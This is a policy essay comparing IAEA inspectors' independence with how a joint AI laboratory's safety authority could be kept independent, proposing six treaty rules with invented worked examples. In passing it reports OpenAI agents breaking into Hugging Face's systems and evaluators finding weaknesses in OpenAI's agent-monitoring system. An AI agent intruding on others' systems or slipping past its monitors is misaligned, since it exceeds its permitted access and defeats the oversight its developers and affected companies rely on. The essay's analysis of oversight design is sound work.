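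### What American diplomats wrote about Amano

The evidence on Amano comes from American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks obtained and The Guardian reported on in 2010. In October 2009, about six weeks before he took office, diplomats at the US mission in Vienna wrote that he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including those on senior appointments and Iran. They also recorded his warning that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be fair-minded and independent. In a July cable, the mission had described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

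Diplomats like to report success, so they may have exaggerated. Still, the cables are evidence that Amano privately assured one member state of his support and that its diplomats hoped to influence him further. They don't show that he took instructions. A government has less need to instruct a Director General who already agrees with it, and the Statute's ban on instructions doesn't stop it from helping to elect such a person.

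Amano's later conduct is a better test, but much of it fits either view of him. His 2011 report on Iran's past weapons work suited Washington, though it drew on much more than American intelligence. His 2015 assessment helped close that investigation, which also suited Washington because President Obama wanted the nuclear deal to go ahead. He differed from Washington more clearly in October 2017, when he stated publicly that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments under the deal as President Trump was preparing to disavow it. If he had been as loyal to Washington as the cables suggest, he could have kept quiet. But he had already secured his third term, which made it easier to disagree.

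### Grossi's campaign for the UN

Argentina nominated Grossi for UN Secretary-General on 26 November 2025. A UN General Assembly resolution had asked candidates with posts in the UN system to "consider" suspending their work to avoid conflicts of interest. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who headed the UN's trade and development body, suspended hers, according to PassBlue's *Grynspan Aims for the High Road in Her UN Secretary-General Race* (2026). Grossi stayed in his post. PassBlue's *Grossi Holds On to His IAEA Job While Running for UN Boss* (2026) reports that he said he had considered the matter seriously, decided that his responsibilities required him to continue, and informed the Board.

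The Director General's candidacy for UN Secretary-General gave individual governments more power over his future. He can win another term as Director General even if one great power opposes him. But to become Secretary-General he needs nine of the 15 votes on the Security Council and no veto, so any of the five permanent members can end his campaign.

Those five want different things on Iran. A gentler report might please Russia and China but would annoy the United States, so Grossi gains little by favouring either side. He has more reason to avoid offending Russia over Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear power station that Russian forces have occupied since 2022. A former senior UN official told PassBlue that Russia might tell Grossi to "back off" and that an acting head could resist more firmly, but called this concern speculative. Ezequiel Jiménez Martínez, a fellow at a research centre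 on international law, expected Grossi to avoid angering the United States. Neither critic identified a finding that Grossi had changed. Sam Daws, who once worked in Kofi Annan's office at the UN, called Grossi a neutral and steady international civil servant.

In the days before Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Grossi repeatedly said he could not be sure that Iran's enrichment programme was entirely peaceful. *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (The National, 2026) reports that Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse to attack. Jean Krasno, who leads a campaign for a woman Secretary-General, asked why he had chosen that moment to repeat what people already knew. An ordinary explanation is that the Board had asked him in November 2024 for a comprehensive report on Iran, which he delivered at the end of May. Argentina had not yet nominated him for Secretary-General,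 though Jiménez thinks he had probably been planning to run since early 2024.

Orinoco Tribune's *Iran to IAEA Chief* reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, later said Grossi had not acted independently at the IAEA and would find it difficult to start doing so at the UN. But Grossi's statements during the campaign didn't consistently favour one side. In September 2026 he called the lack of access a matter of Iran's compliance, which was unwelcome to Tehran's allies on the Council. The next month he said he saw no signs of Iran trying to rebuild its damaged plants, which did not help anyone arguing for further strikes.

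Grossi raised stronger suspicions on 16 November 2026, four days before a Security Council poll, when he proposed Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, as Deputy Director General for nuclear energy. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 over his role in extending Russian regulation to Zaporizhzhia. Greenpeace warned the Board that Russia might have leverage over a candidate who needed its support, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*. In La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026), Grossi called the choice a staffing matter within his powers and said that when he appointed someone he was not appointing a country.

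Grossi confirmed the appointment on his own authority within the week. The Board has to approve new inspectors, but it did not have to approve this deputy. Ukraine demanded that Grossi revoke the decision, citing the Statute's standards of integrity and independence, according to UNN's *Ukraine demands the cancellation of the appointment of a sanctioned Russian official*.

The timing looks bad, but Grossi may have followed custom. Russians have headed the nuclear energy department most of the time since 1982, according to the Russian magazine Profil. Even so, Grossi could have looked for a Russian with no connection to the occupied plant. The appointment gives Ferapontov no authority over inspectors, since his department supports civilian nuclear power, as he told the Russian state news agency TASS (*Newly appointed IAEA deputy director general from Russia to be in charge*).

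If Grossi hoped to win Russia's vote, there is no sign that he succeeded. Three permanent members opposed him on 20 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Two Veto-Wielding Powers Reject Costa Rica's Grynspan as UN Chief in Poll* (2026). In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he received seven votes in favour and eight against, three of them again from permanent members. Perfil's *Bloqueo en Naciones Unidas* (2026) names the three as Britain, China and Russia, but the ballots are secret. If Perfil is right, the appointment didn't win Russia over, but Grossi could still have made it for that purpose.

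The contest for UN secretary-general was still open on 4 December 2026, when ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that diplomats were focusing on two candidates other than Grossi. His current term as IAEA Director General runs until December 2027, so if he loses, he may spend another year dealing with governments that voted against him.

### Contracts, rotation and secondment

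The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, so most professional employees start on a fixed-term contract of about three years, which the agency can extend. They normally leave after seven years, although the agency keeps some longer, including inspectors with scarce skills.

Limited-term contracts bring in people with recent experience of nuclear plants, but they can also weaken inspectors' loyalty to the IAEA. An inspector who wants her contract extended may avoid a quarrel with a government that could complain to her managers. If she expects to leave after seven years, she must also consider her next employer, which may well be the nuclear authority or a nuclear company in her own country.

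Short careers also cost the agency expertise. Suppose an inspector needs two years to learn the job. If she stays for seven years on average, then at any time the share of inspectors still learning is

2 ÷ 7 ≈ 29%,

or about 79 of the agency's 275 inspectors. If the average career lasted 14 years, the number would fall to about 39. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, warned in 2005 that the agency's personnel rules made it harder to keep experienced staff.

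The agency can also rotate inspectors between countries, so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. But an inspector who moves takes her knowledge of the plant with her. If two inspectors cover a plant and the agency moves only one at a time, the one who stays can teach the newcomer.

Secondment, in which a government lends an official who is expected to return, ties staff more closely to their governments. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN, sought asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN refused to keep him when his contract expired, partly because he had come on secondment, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice left that refusal in place. An inspector in his position would have known that she could lose both her IAEA job and her job at home if she broke with her government. Cost-free experts, whose governments also pay them,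 may feel even more dependent on those governments.

The Statute makes competence the first criterion in recruitment, followed by due regard to members' contributions and to a wide geographical spread. States asking for posts can therefore cite their contributions if they are rich or geography if they are poorer. In 1981 the General Conference asked for a substantial increase in staff from developing countries, a request discussed in the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat*. A mix of nationalities makes it harder for one government to dominate the inspectorate, but strict quotas would make it harder to hire enrichment specialists, who come from few countries.

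Custom also affects who gets the senior posts. The last five heads of the Department of Safeguards came from Belgium, Finland and Italy, so no national of a nuclear-weapon state has been in charge of inspections during that time. Developing countries can still fairly ask why the job keeps going to Western Europeans.

### A single term

Ivonne Baki, another candidate for UN Secretary-General, proposed limiting the winner to one five-year term so that they could make tough decisions without worrying about re-election, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. The same argument applies to the IAEA. If ElBaradei had been limited to one term, the United States could not have threatened to block his reappointment.

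However, a single seven-year term that began in December 1997 would have ended in December 2004, in the middle of the Iran investigation. Washington would have been rid of ElBaradei without having to persuade anyone. The Board would also lose capable Directors General just when they knew the work best, and it would have to wait longer to replace a poor one.

A single term would not stop candidates from making private promises before the election, as Amano seems to have done. It could worsen the problem in Grossi's case, because every Director General would have to look for another job, and governments control many of the attractive ones.

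The best arrangement is probably a single seven-year term, with mandatory leave for any Director General who runs for another international office. A deputy would sign the agency's reports until the contest ended. The deputy might still feel loyal to the absent Director General, but would not need five governments' approval for a new job.

The longer term would require an amendment to the Statute. Two-thirds of the General Conference would have to vote for it, and then two-thirds of all members, about 120 governments, would have to accept it. An amendment to enlarge the Board, which the conference approved in 1999, is still not in force. The Board could introduce mandatory leave much sooner, because the Statute already requires the Director General to work under regulations that the Board adopts.

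## How an AI laboratory's safety authority differs from a nuclear inspectorate

Governments that jointly owned an AI laboratory would have to decide who appoints, pays and can overrule its safety officials. The IAEA's experience is relevant to those decisions only where the officials' work resembles that of safeguards inspectors.

People use the nuclear comparison for two different institutions. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect AI developers in many countries, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. A joint laboratory would build advanced AI itself, and its safety authority would work inside the laboratory, alongside the researchers it checks. The states that own the laboratory would also control the safety authority.

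### What the proposals say about independence

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates oversight from safety research. Its Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and might check that states follow them. The most intrusive checks would be inspections of large data centres. The organization could check compliance alone or with industry groups, so the paper leaves open how independent of the industry it would be. An AI Safety Project, modelled partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, would research how to make AI safe but have no authority over developers. Ho and colleagues call for "a clear buffer" between experts and policymakers only for a scientific commission that would assess AI's risks.

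*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes something closer to a joint laboratory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most human intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computing. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and stop building if it could not prove them safe. The proposal doesn't say who would judge the proof or order the stop. It mentions a monitoring agency for safety techniques and an IAEA-style auditor as a possible complement, but doesn't say whom either would answer to.

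*Taking control*, a companion proposal by Miotti and Wasil (2023), would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe. This would involve politicians in the safety judgement itself. The IAEA at least separates the inspectors' technical finding from the Board's verdict.

"CERN for AI" is a looser label. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signalled support for a €100 billion version in July 2024, according to a Euractiv headline cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper treats an IAEA for AI and a US-led partnership of allies as separate institutions. The comparison with CERN explains why states might share expensive machines, but it doesn't explain who could switch them off.

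Executives of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and lets the companies choose their own auditors.

### One site with several owners

The IAEA has a separate agreement with each of about 190 states, while a laboratory's safety authority could work on one site under one founding treaty. It would not need each state to accept its inspectors before every posting, and no country could complain that another got lighter inspections. Its officials could also stay on site all year. These conditions would make independence easier, although officials who spend every day with the researchers may come to share their hopes for the next model. The advantage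 would also shrink if the laboratory had several sites, and Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of up to nine.

The owners' interests make independence harder for an AI laboratory's safety authority than for the IAEA. When IAEA inspectors criticise Iran, most governments on the Board lose nothing and some welcome the criticism, but if a safety authority halts the laboratory's main project, every owner loses. If five states each pay €2 billion a year for the project, a three-month halt means that each pays €500 million for idle machines and staff, and none has an obvious interest in defending the decision.

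The owners do have some reasons to want an independent authority. An accident would hurt them too, and each would want to know that the others weren't secretly steering the work. They could also accept a failed safety test with less embarrassment than a state feels when the Board finds it in breach, because the fault would lie in a model rather than in a government's conduct.

A state that hosted the only laboratory would have physical control of it. Its police could enter the building and its grid operator could cut the power, so the government could shut out the whole safety authority within hours. Iran, by contrast, can close its own plants but not the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna.

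Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. A small host has less reason than a great power to seize the laboratory, but it is also less able to protect the laboratory from a great power. The risk of the host seizing the laboratory is greatest if the host is also the largest owner and supplies most of the staff.

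### Copies that leave nothing missing

Von Knebel points out in *Case Study* that nuclear safeguards track materials more than activities or safety procedures. This works because a kilogram of uranium can't be in two places at once. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so an annual stocktaking would find nothing missing.

Copying is also fast. If the file takes up one terabyte and the thief has a connection of ten gigabits per second, the transfer takes

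8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Afterwards nobody can tell from the original how many copies exist. The safety authority would have to prevent the theft or catch it in the access records, which the laboratory's own staff would probably keep. It would therefore depend heavily on the people it was checking, which makes independence harder.

Working inside the laboratory, the authority could read the training records and test the model itself. Nuclear inspectors rarely get such direct evidence and may have to work out what a state did years ago from a few specks of dust. But tests of AI models are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that results may reveal little about a model's behaviour outside the test. The IAEA can say how large a measurement error to expect at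 a fuel plant, but there is no comparable figure for AI, so an owner who dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it as opinion.

### Hours to act and the power to stop

The IAEA's shortest timeliness goal is a month, but an AI laboratory may have much less time. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ arithmetic operations as the limit on training outside MAGIC. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It reaches the limit in

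10²⁴ ÷ (20,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Crossing the limit does not make a model dangerous, but the example shows how far a training run can get before a committee of governments has agreed on a date to meet. An official who needs its permission to act would often get it too late. Short deadlines do leave governments less time to lobby her about a particular run, so they would probably put pressure on her earlier, when they chose her and wrote her rules.

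The IAEA can't order a plant to stop operating and has to refer non-compliance to outside bodies, which von Knebel says makes the process prone to politicisation. A safety authority that could halt training on its own wouldn't have to wait for a Security Council vote. But governments would have much more reason to pressure it, because changing one official's mind could save a whole project.

The authority would also make expensive mistakes. Suppose it reviews 100 training runs a year, of which two are dangerous. It stops 90% of the dangerous runs, but also 10% of the safe ones. On average it will make

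0.9 × 2 = 1.8 justified stops and 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 false alarms.

In this example, which uses invented percentages, more than four in five of the runs the authority stopped would be stopped by mistake, even though it caught nearly every dangerous run. Owners who wanted to curb its powers could point to nine or ten costly errors in the first year. An inspector who can only report makes fewer enemies. The power to stop runs therefore makes the authority more useful but its independence harder to protect.

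Secrecy could weaken the power to report as well. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them. If the same rule covered safety officials, they could not tell the public when the owners rejected their warnings. The IAEA's Director General can at least report a state's refusal to 35 governments.

### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

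Critics can argue that nuclear inspection works because a bomb needs rare material and large plants, while dangerous AI may soon need neither. Ho and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this argument. They note that billions of people already use AI and that models that were the most advanced a year ago are now widely available. They also cite research showing that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that costs €100 million today would cost €100,000 in six years, and no inspectorate could monitor everyone with that much money. States may also refuse inspections that could reveal secrets to their rivals.

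The reply is that the most advanced models still need large data centres with specialised chips. A few countries dominate the supply of those chips, so inspectors could track the chips. Ho and colleagues add that automated monitoring might let inspectors examine a training run closely without learning its secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better algorithms will weaken the link between computing power and capability, and propose lowering the computing limit over time.

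Lowering the limit would gain time, but it doesn't fully answer the critics because there would be more sites to inspect. Their argument is strong against an IAEA for AI that promises to keep a capability from everyone for decades, but much weaker against a safety authority in a joint laboratory, which mainly has to judge what that laboratory does next. The authority could still face the IAEA's problems with refused inspectors, late dues and delayed referrals, because governments caused those problems and would also own the laboratory.

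A laboratory with a monopoly would still need inspections elsewhere to check that nobody was training a rival model. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that member states impose the limit on cloud-computing companies and verify each other's enforcement. The laboratory would then depend on the kind of cooperation between states that the IAEA has often struggled to get.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

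No joint laboratory exists, so the closest real test is the work of outside evaluators inside private AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in "embedded" evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports.

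Anthropic now has a team in place. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, the company announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI. The team has six members, with offices and computers at the company. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

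| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 | METR |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

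OpenAI was further behind. In October it wrote that it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Later that month METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That access was useful, but it fell short of a permanent team.

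METR has shown that it can publicly disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't always check METR's reasons, though. METR published its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details could help others develop AI faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this review was separate from the embedded programme.

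An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows a less direct kind of influence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days examining the records. They needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings but, according to Reuters, admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. IAEA inspectors have often been suspected of softening reports to keep their access, but they have rarely given such a frank account themselves.

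Embedded evaluators can't stop the work either, and no treaty obliges a company to let them in.

### Who could do the work

The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. The IAEA, for comparison, has about 275 inspectors.

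Hiring more evaluators would be difficult. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on AGI. The estimate is rough and may well be too low. But if it were right, ten laboratories with six evaluators each would need 60 people, nearly a third of those safety specialists.

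The shortage makes it harder to insist on evaluators with no ties to the company. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic has also chosen the AI business of Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Accenture has closer ties to Anthropic, which will pay for its work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

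A joint laboratory with a monopoly could make this dependence worse. Hausenloy and colleagues want clauses that would stop MAGIC's scientists from joining similar projects after they leave. If these clauses also covered safety officials, it would be harder for officials to do a company favours and then take a job there, but they would have almost nowhere else to use their skills. An IAEA inspector who falls out with her managers can look for work at nuclear regulators in dozens of countries.

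## Rules that could keep an AI laboratory's safety authority independent

States founding a joint AI laboratory could settle its safety authority's powers before they have a model to argue about. The IAEA's history suggests six rules for the founding treaty. All six leave the members in charge as a group but limit what any one member can do alone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI development. The treaty would not set up a joint laboratory, but it is a useful comparison because it also needs a budget, inspectors and someone who can overrule them. Its technical body would answer to an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

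### Rule 1: Members accept the evaluators when they join

In 2023 Iran removed about a third of the IAEA's core group of experienced inspectors in the country, and it didn't have to give a reason. A member of the laboratory would approve a list of evaluators when it joined, and could strike out names then without explanation. To remove anyone later, it would have to give a reason and wait until an equally qualified replacement had started work. New names would join the list after 30 days unless a member objected, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

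This could go badly wrong if an evaluator is a spy. Under the convention, an objection to an accepted inspector takes effect after 30 days. That delay may be tolerable at a chemical plant, but someone with access to a model's weights could copy them in minutes. A member therefore needs the power to cut off an evaluator's access to the weights immediately, on suspicion alone. The evaluator would keep her post and continue to read test results while a small panel heard the evidence in confidence.

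A hostile member could then suspend everyone's access just before an awkward test. The treaty can address this by requiring a high-risk run to stop whenever too few evaluators have full access to it. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for medium-sized training runs, which couldn't begin until American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved them in writing. This addition makes the rule well worth having, because a member that removes evaluators would delay the project. Otherwise, members would suspend evaluators' access instead of removing them.

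### Rule 2: The treaty itself requires early notice of training runs

Iran dropped the IAEA's rule on early design information, which was in a side arrangement, while insisting that it still honoured its main agreement. An American rule on AI was even easier to drop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recalls that President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government if they planned to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. His successor reversed the order in January 2025.

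The laboratory's founding treaty should require notice of any large training run, perhaps 90 days before it starts, and should make a missed deadline a breach of the treaty.

But treaties are slow to change, and the definition of a large run will soon be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft requires monitoring above 10²² operations. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² after

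ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years,

and could then escape monitoring. (Their draft also bans the research that makes training more efficient, partly for this reason.) Nuclear safeguards had a similar problem. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer than those that a majority vote could settle, and fewer states apply them.

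The solution is to put the duty to report runs in the treaty and the reporting threshold in an annex. The authority could lower the threshold immediately, but only a vote of the members could raise it. Scher and colleagues are more cautious. Under their draft, urgent changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. That limit seems unnecessary for a duty to report, because reporting a few extra runs takes little work.

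A reporting rule based on size alone would also miss some dangerous models. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever computing grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The laboratory could adopt all three requirements and still have a simple rule. A state that plans to use the laboratory honestly has little reason to resist such a rule.

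### Rule 3: Scrutiny follows published criteria

Many states distrusted the IAEA's state-level approach partly because they couldn't see how the agency weighed the factors it considered. Von Knebel counts equal treatment among the reasons safeguards succeeded. The laboratory's safety authority would judge projects instead of countries, but a country that sponsors a project may still suspect the authority of bias against it.

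The authority should publish what leads to closer scrutiny and how much each factor counts. A run might score points for its size, for how long the model can work unsupervised and for its access to outside networks. Any run above a set score would get full-time evaluators, regardless of which member wanted the run.

Researchers would learn to stay just below the line. If a run of 10²⁴ operations gets full-time evaluators, a team in a hurry may plan one of 9 × 10²³, or train the model in two stages that each fall short. Counting the stages together deals with the second trick. For the first, the authority could publish its criteria but keep its tests secret, and give one in ten low-scoring runs the full check at random. A team that tried to slip five runs past the evaluators would then face a

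1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

chance that at least one of them got the full check.

Writing criteria precise enough to use may be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse compared AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 and found that only xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous abilities, but it had not said what scores would trigger a response. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a system can do, but note that nobody can reliably predict this before training. The authority would therefore have to judge a training run by its size before it starts and by test results once it is under way.

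This rule protects independence only modestly. It gives the authority a good answer to accusations of bias, but it wouldn't stop a member determined to interfere.

### Rule 4: The authority has its own means of detection

The IAEA often needs tips from governments to find hidden sites. The organisation set up under the nuclear test ban treaty has less need of them because it has built its own worldwide network of sensor stations. The network, which is planned to have 300 stations, detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, according to Baker. The organisation spent about $100 million on verification in 2020, and the network operates even though the treaty is still not in force.

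An AI laboratory's safety authority should likewise own and maintain its equipment, such as electricity meters, and its records of chip activity, which should reveal tampering. It should also have a confidential channel for reports from the laboratory's staff. The draft by Scher and colleagues cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, and the laboratory's secrecy rules would need the same exception.

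Scher and colleagues disagree with the rest of this rule. Their technical body relies mainly on member states' intelligence services, because no international body has ever been given enough capability of its own and governments already have strong reasons to watch each other. Their reasoning is sound for a body that must find secret data centres worldwide, but a laboratory's authority mostly has to watch buildings whose location it knows.

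The comparison with nuclear tests has a weakness, though. Sensors in other countries can detect the waves from a nuclear explosion without the tester's help. A training run produces no such signal, so the authority would have to put its meters in the host country, where the host could disconnect them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, in which chips would compute only while they received signed confirmation that an internationally approved check was running. It rates this design as moderately feasible and one to four years away. If the design worked, cutting the authority's connection would also stop the chips. Simple meters are worth installing in the meantime, because a host that disconnects one at least leaves a dated record of doing so.

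### Rule 5: Dues follow a formula, and nobody pays for a named inspection

In June 2026 the IAEA had only enough money to operate until mid-August because member states were late paying their dues, even though a formula had long set what each state owes. A formula fixed for several years would spare the laboratory's safety authority an annual argument about its budget, but it wouldn't force members to pay.

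The laboratory can solve this in a way the IAEA can't. Members could pay a single bill for research and safety, and the authority could take a fixed share of the planned total before the researchers got anything. If that share were 1%, members would have to withhold more than 99% of their dues before the authority ran short, and by then the researchers would be receiving nothing.

The rule would also stop a member from paying for extra tests on a rival's favourite project. Gifts could go into a general fund that the authority spent as it saw fit. Some donors would lose interest on those terms, which is a drawback if an urgent problem needs money quickly.

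Large contributors have a better objection, which is that they would lose their usual way of disciplining a wasteful authority. They could still send in auditors and argue for a smaller share when the formula was renewed, perhaps every five years. That is enough control over a body that takes 1% of the budget. Scher and colleagues would leave governments with far more control. In their draft, the Council decides who pays what and adopts the budget by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it.

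### Rule 6: A finding takes effect unless members reverse it

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but took 15 months to report it to the Security Council. Under the sixth rule, a run would pause as soon as evaluators found that the model had crossed a published danger threshold. Members could restart it within 14 days by four votes out of five. Otherwise, the pause would last until the model passed new tests.

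The inspectorate for chemical weapons already uses this kind of vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a state requests a short-notice inspection of another, the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, an on-site inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council approved it, according to Baker.

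| | Votes needed | States that can save the inspection | States that can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 41 members | 31 to stop it, if all vote | 11 | 31 |
| Nuclear test ban, 51 members | 30 to approve it | 30 | 22 |

Both treaties use these votes to decide whether inspectors may visit a location. Neither vote makes a state halt its own project, so the treaties are a better precedent for the voting method than for a power to halt projects.

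The power to pause would also produce false alarms. In the last section's invented example, an authority that reviewed 100 runs a year stopped nearly ten safe ones by mistake. A second opinion would help. Suppose a pause lapses after three days unless another evaluator, who hasn't seen her colleague's work, agrees with it. If their mistakes are independent, the number of long pauses imposed on safe runs falls to

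98 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1 a year.

But both evaluators would have to recognise a dangerous run, so the authority would miss 19% of dangerous runs instead of 10%. Evaluators who use the same tests will also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain from requiring two signatures would be smaller. Members might reasonably accept this drawback for moderate dangers and require only one signature for the worst.

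Scher and colleagues also let their technical body order a pause, but any Council member could veto it. If a laboratory's host had that veto, the safety authority could stop only the runs that the host didn't much care about. Of the six rules, this one does the most to keep a finding from becoming mere advice, but it is also the one governments are most likely to refuse.

### One training run under both sets of rules

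Suppose a laboratory has five members. The host pays 40% of the dues, and members B, C, D and E pay 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. The laboratory costs €10 billion a year, including €100 million for its safety authority. Three of the evaluators can test whether a model is able to break into computer networks, and the test takes two of them. (All of this is invented.)

On 1 June the laboratory starts a training run that should last 120 days, until 28 September. Three weeks later, early results suggest that the model is becoming good at attacking networks. The host withdraws its acceptance of two of the three specialists and announces that it won't pay its dues to the authority this year.

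| | IAEA-style rules | The six rules |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the run | Two weeks, since the host has abandoned a longer deadline in a side arrangement | 90 days |
| Reason for close scrutiny | A confidential plan, which the host calls biased | A published score |
| The two specialists | Leave at once, with no reason given | Stay until replacements start, or the run stops |
| Records of the run | Come from the laboratory's own staff | Also come from the authority's equipment |
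| Unpaid dues | The authority runs out of money on 6 September | The authority is fully funded |
| Decision | The members must vote to stop the run | The members must vote to restart it |

Under the IAEA-style rules, members pay separately for research and safety, so the host can pay for the run and not for the evaluators. The authority has €60 million from the other four members and a reserve of one month's spending, about €8.3 million. That lasts

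68.3 ÷ 100 × 365 ≈ 249 days,

which is 22 days too short to see the run finish. The evaluators couldn't do much in the meantime anyway, because the one remaining specialist can't carry out the test alone. She reports that the authority doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. B and C vote to stop the run, the host and D vote against, and E abstains. The motion fails and training continues.

Under the six rules, the host has worse options. If it suspends the two specialists' access to the weights, the run stops for lack of evaluators. If it only asks for their removal, they stay long enough to finish the test. Withholding dues doesn't help either, because the authority takes its €100 million from the €6 billion the others have paid, while the laboratory is €4 billion short.

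Say the specialists finish the test and find that the model has crossed the threshold. The run pauses, and the host asks the others to restart it. Nobody has changed their mind, so the host and D vote for a restart, B and C vote against, and E abstains. A restart needs four votes, so the run stays paused.

The same five governments, with the same opinions, have reached opposite results, mainly because a different side needed the votes each time. The other rules matter because they allowed the specialists to reach a finding. With only the sixth rule, the host could have prevented the finding by removing the specialists.

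The six rules can fail even if everyone obeys them. If the host persuades three of the others, it can lawfully restart a dangerous run within a day. The evaluators may also pause a safe run by mistake. If that run occupies half the laboratory, each idle week wastes about €96 million, of which the host pays €38 million. After a few mistaken pauses, E might stop abstaining.

### Why states might refuse to join

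The host state would have the most to give up under such rules, and it is also the member that the laboratory can least do without. A member that pays 10% of the costs gains from rules that restrain the host, but a host that pays 40% and supplies the land, power and perhaps most of the chips may wonder why it needs partners.

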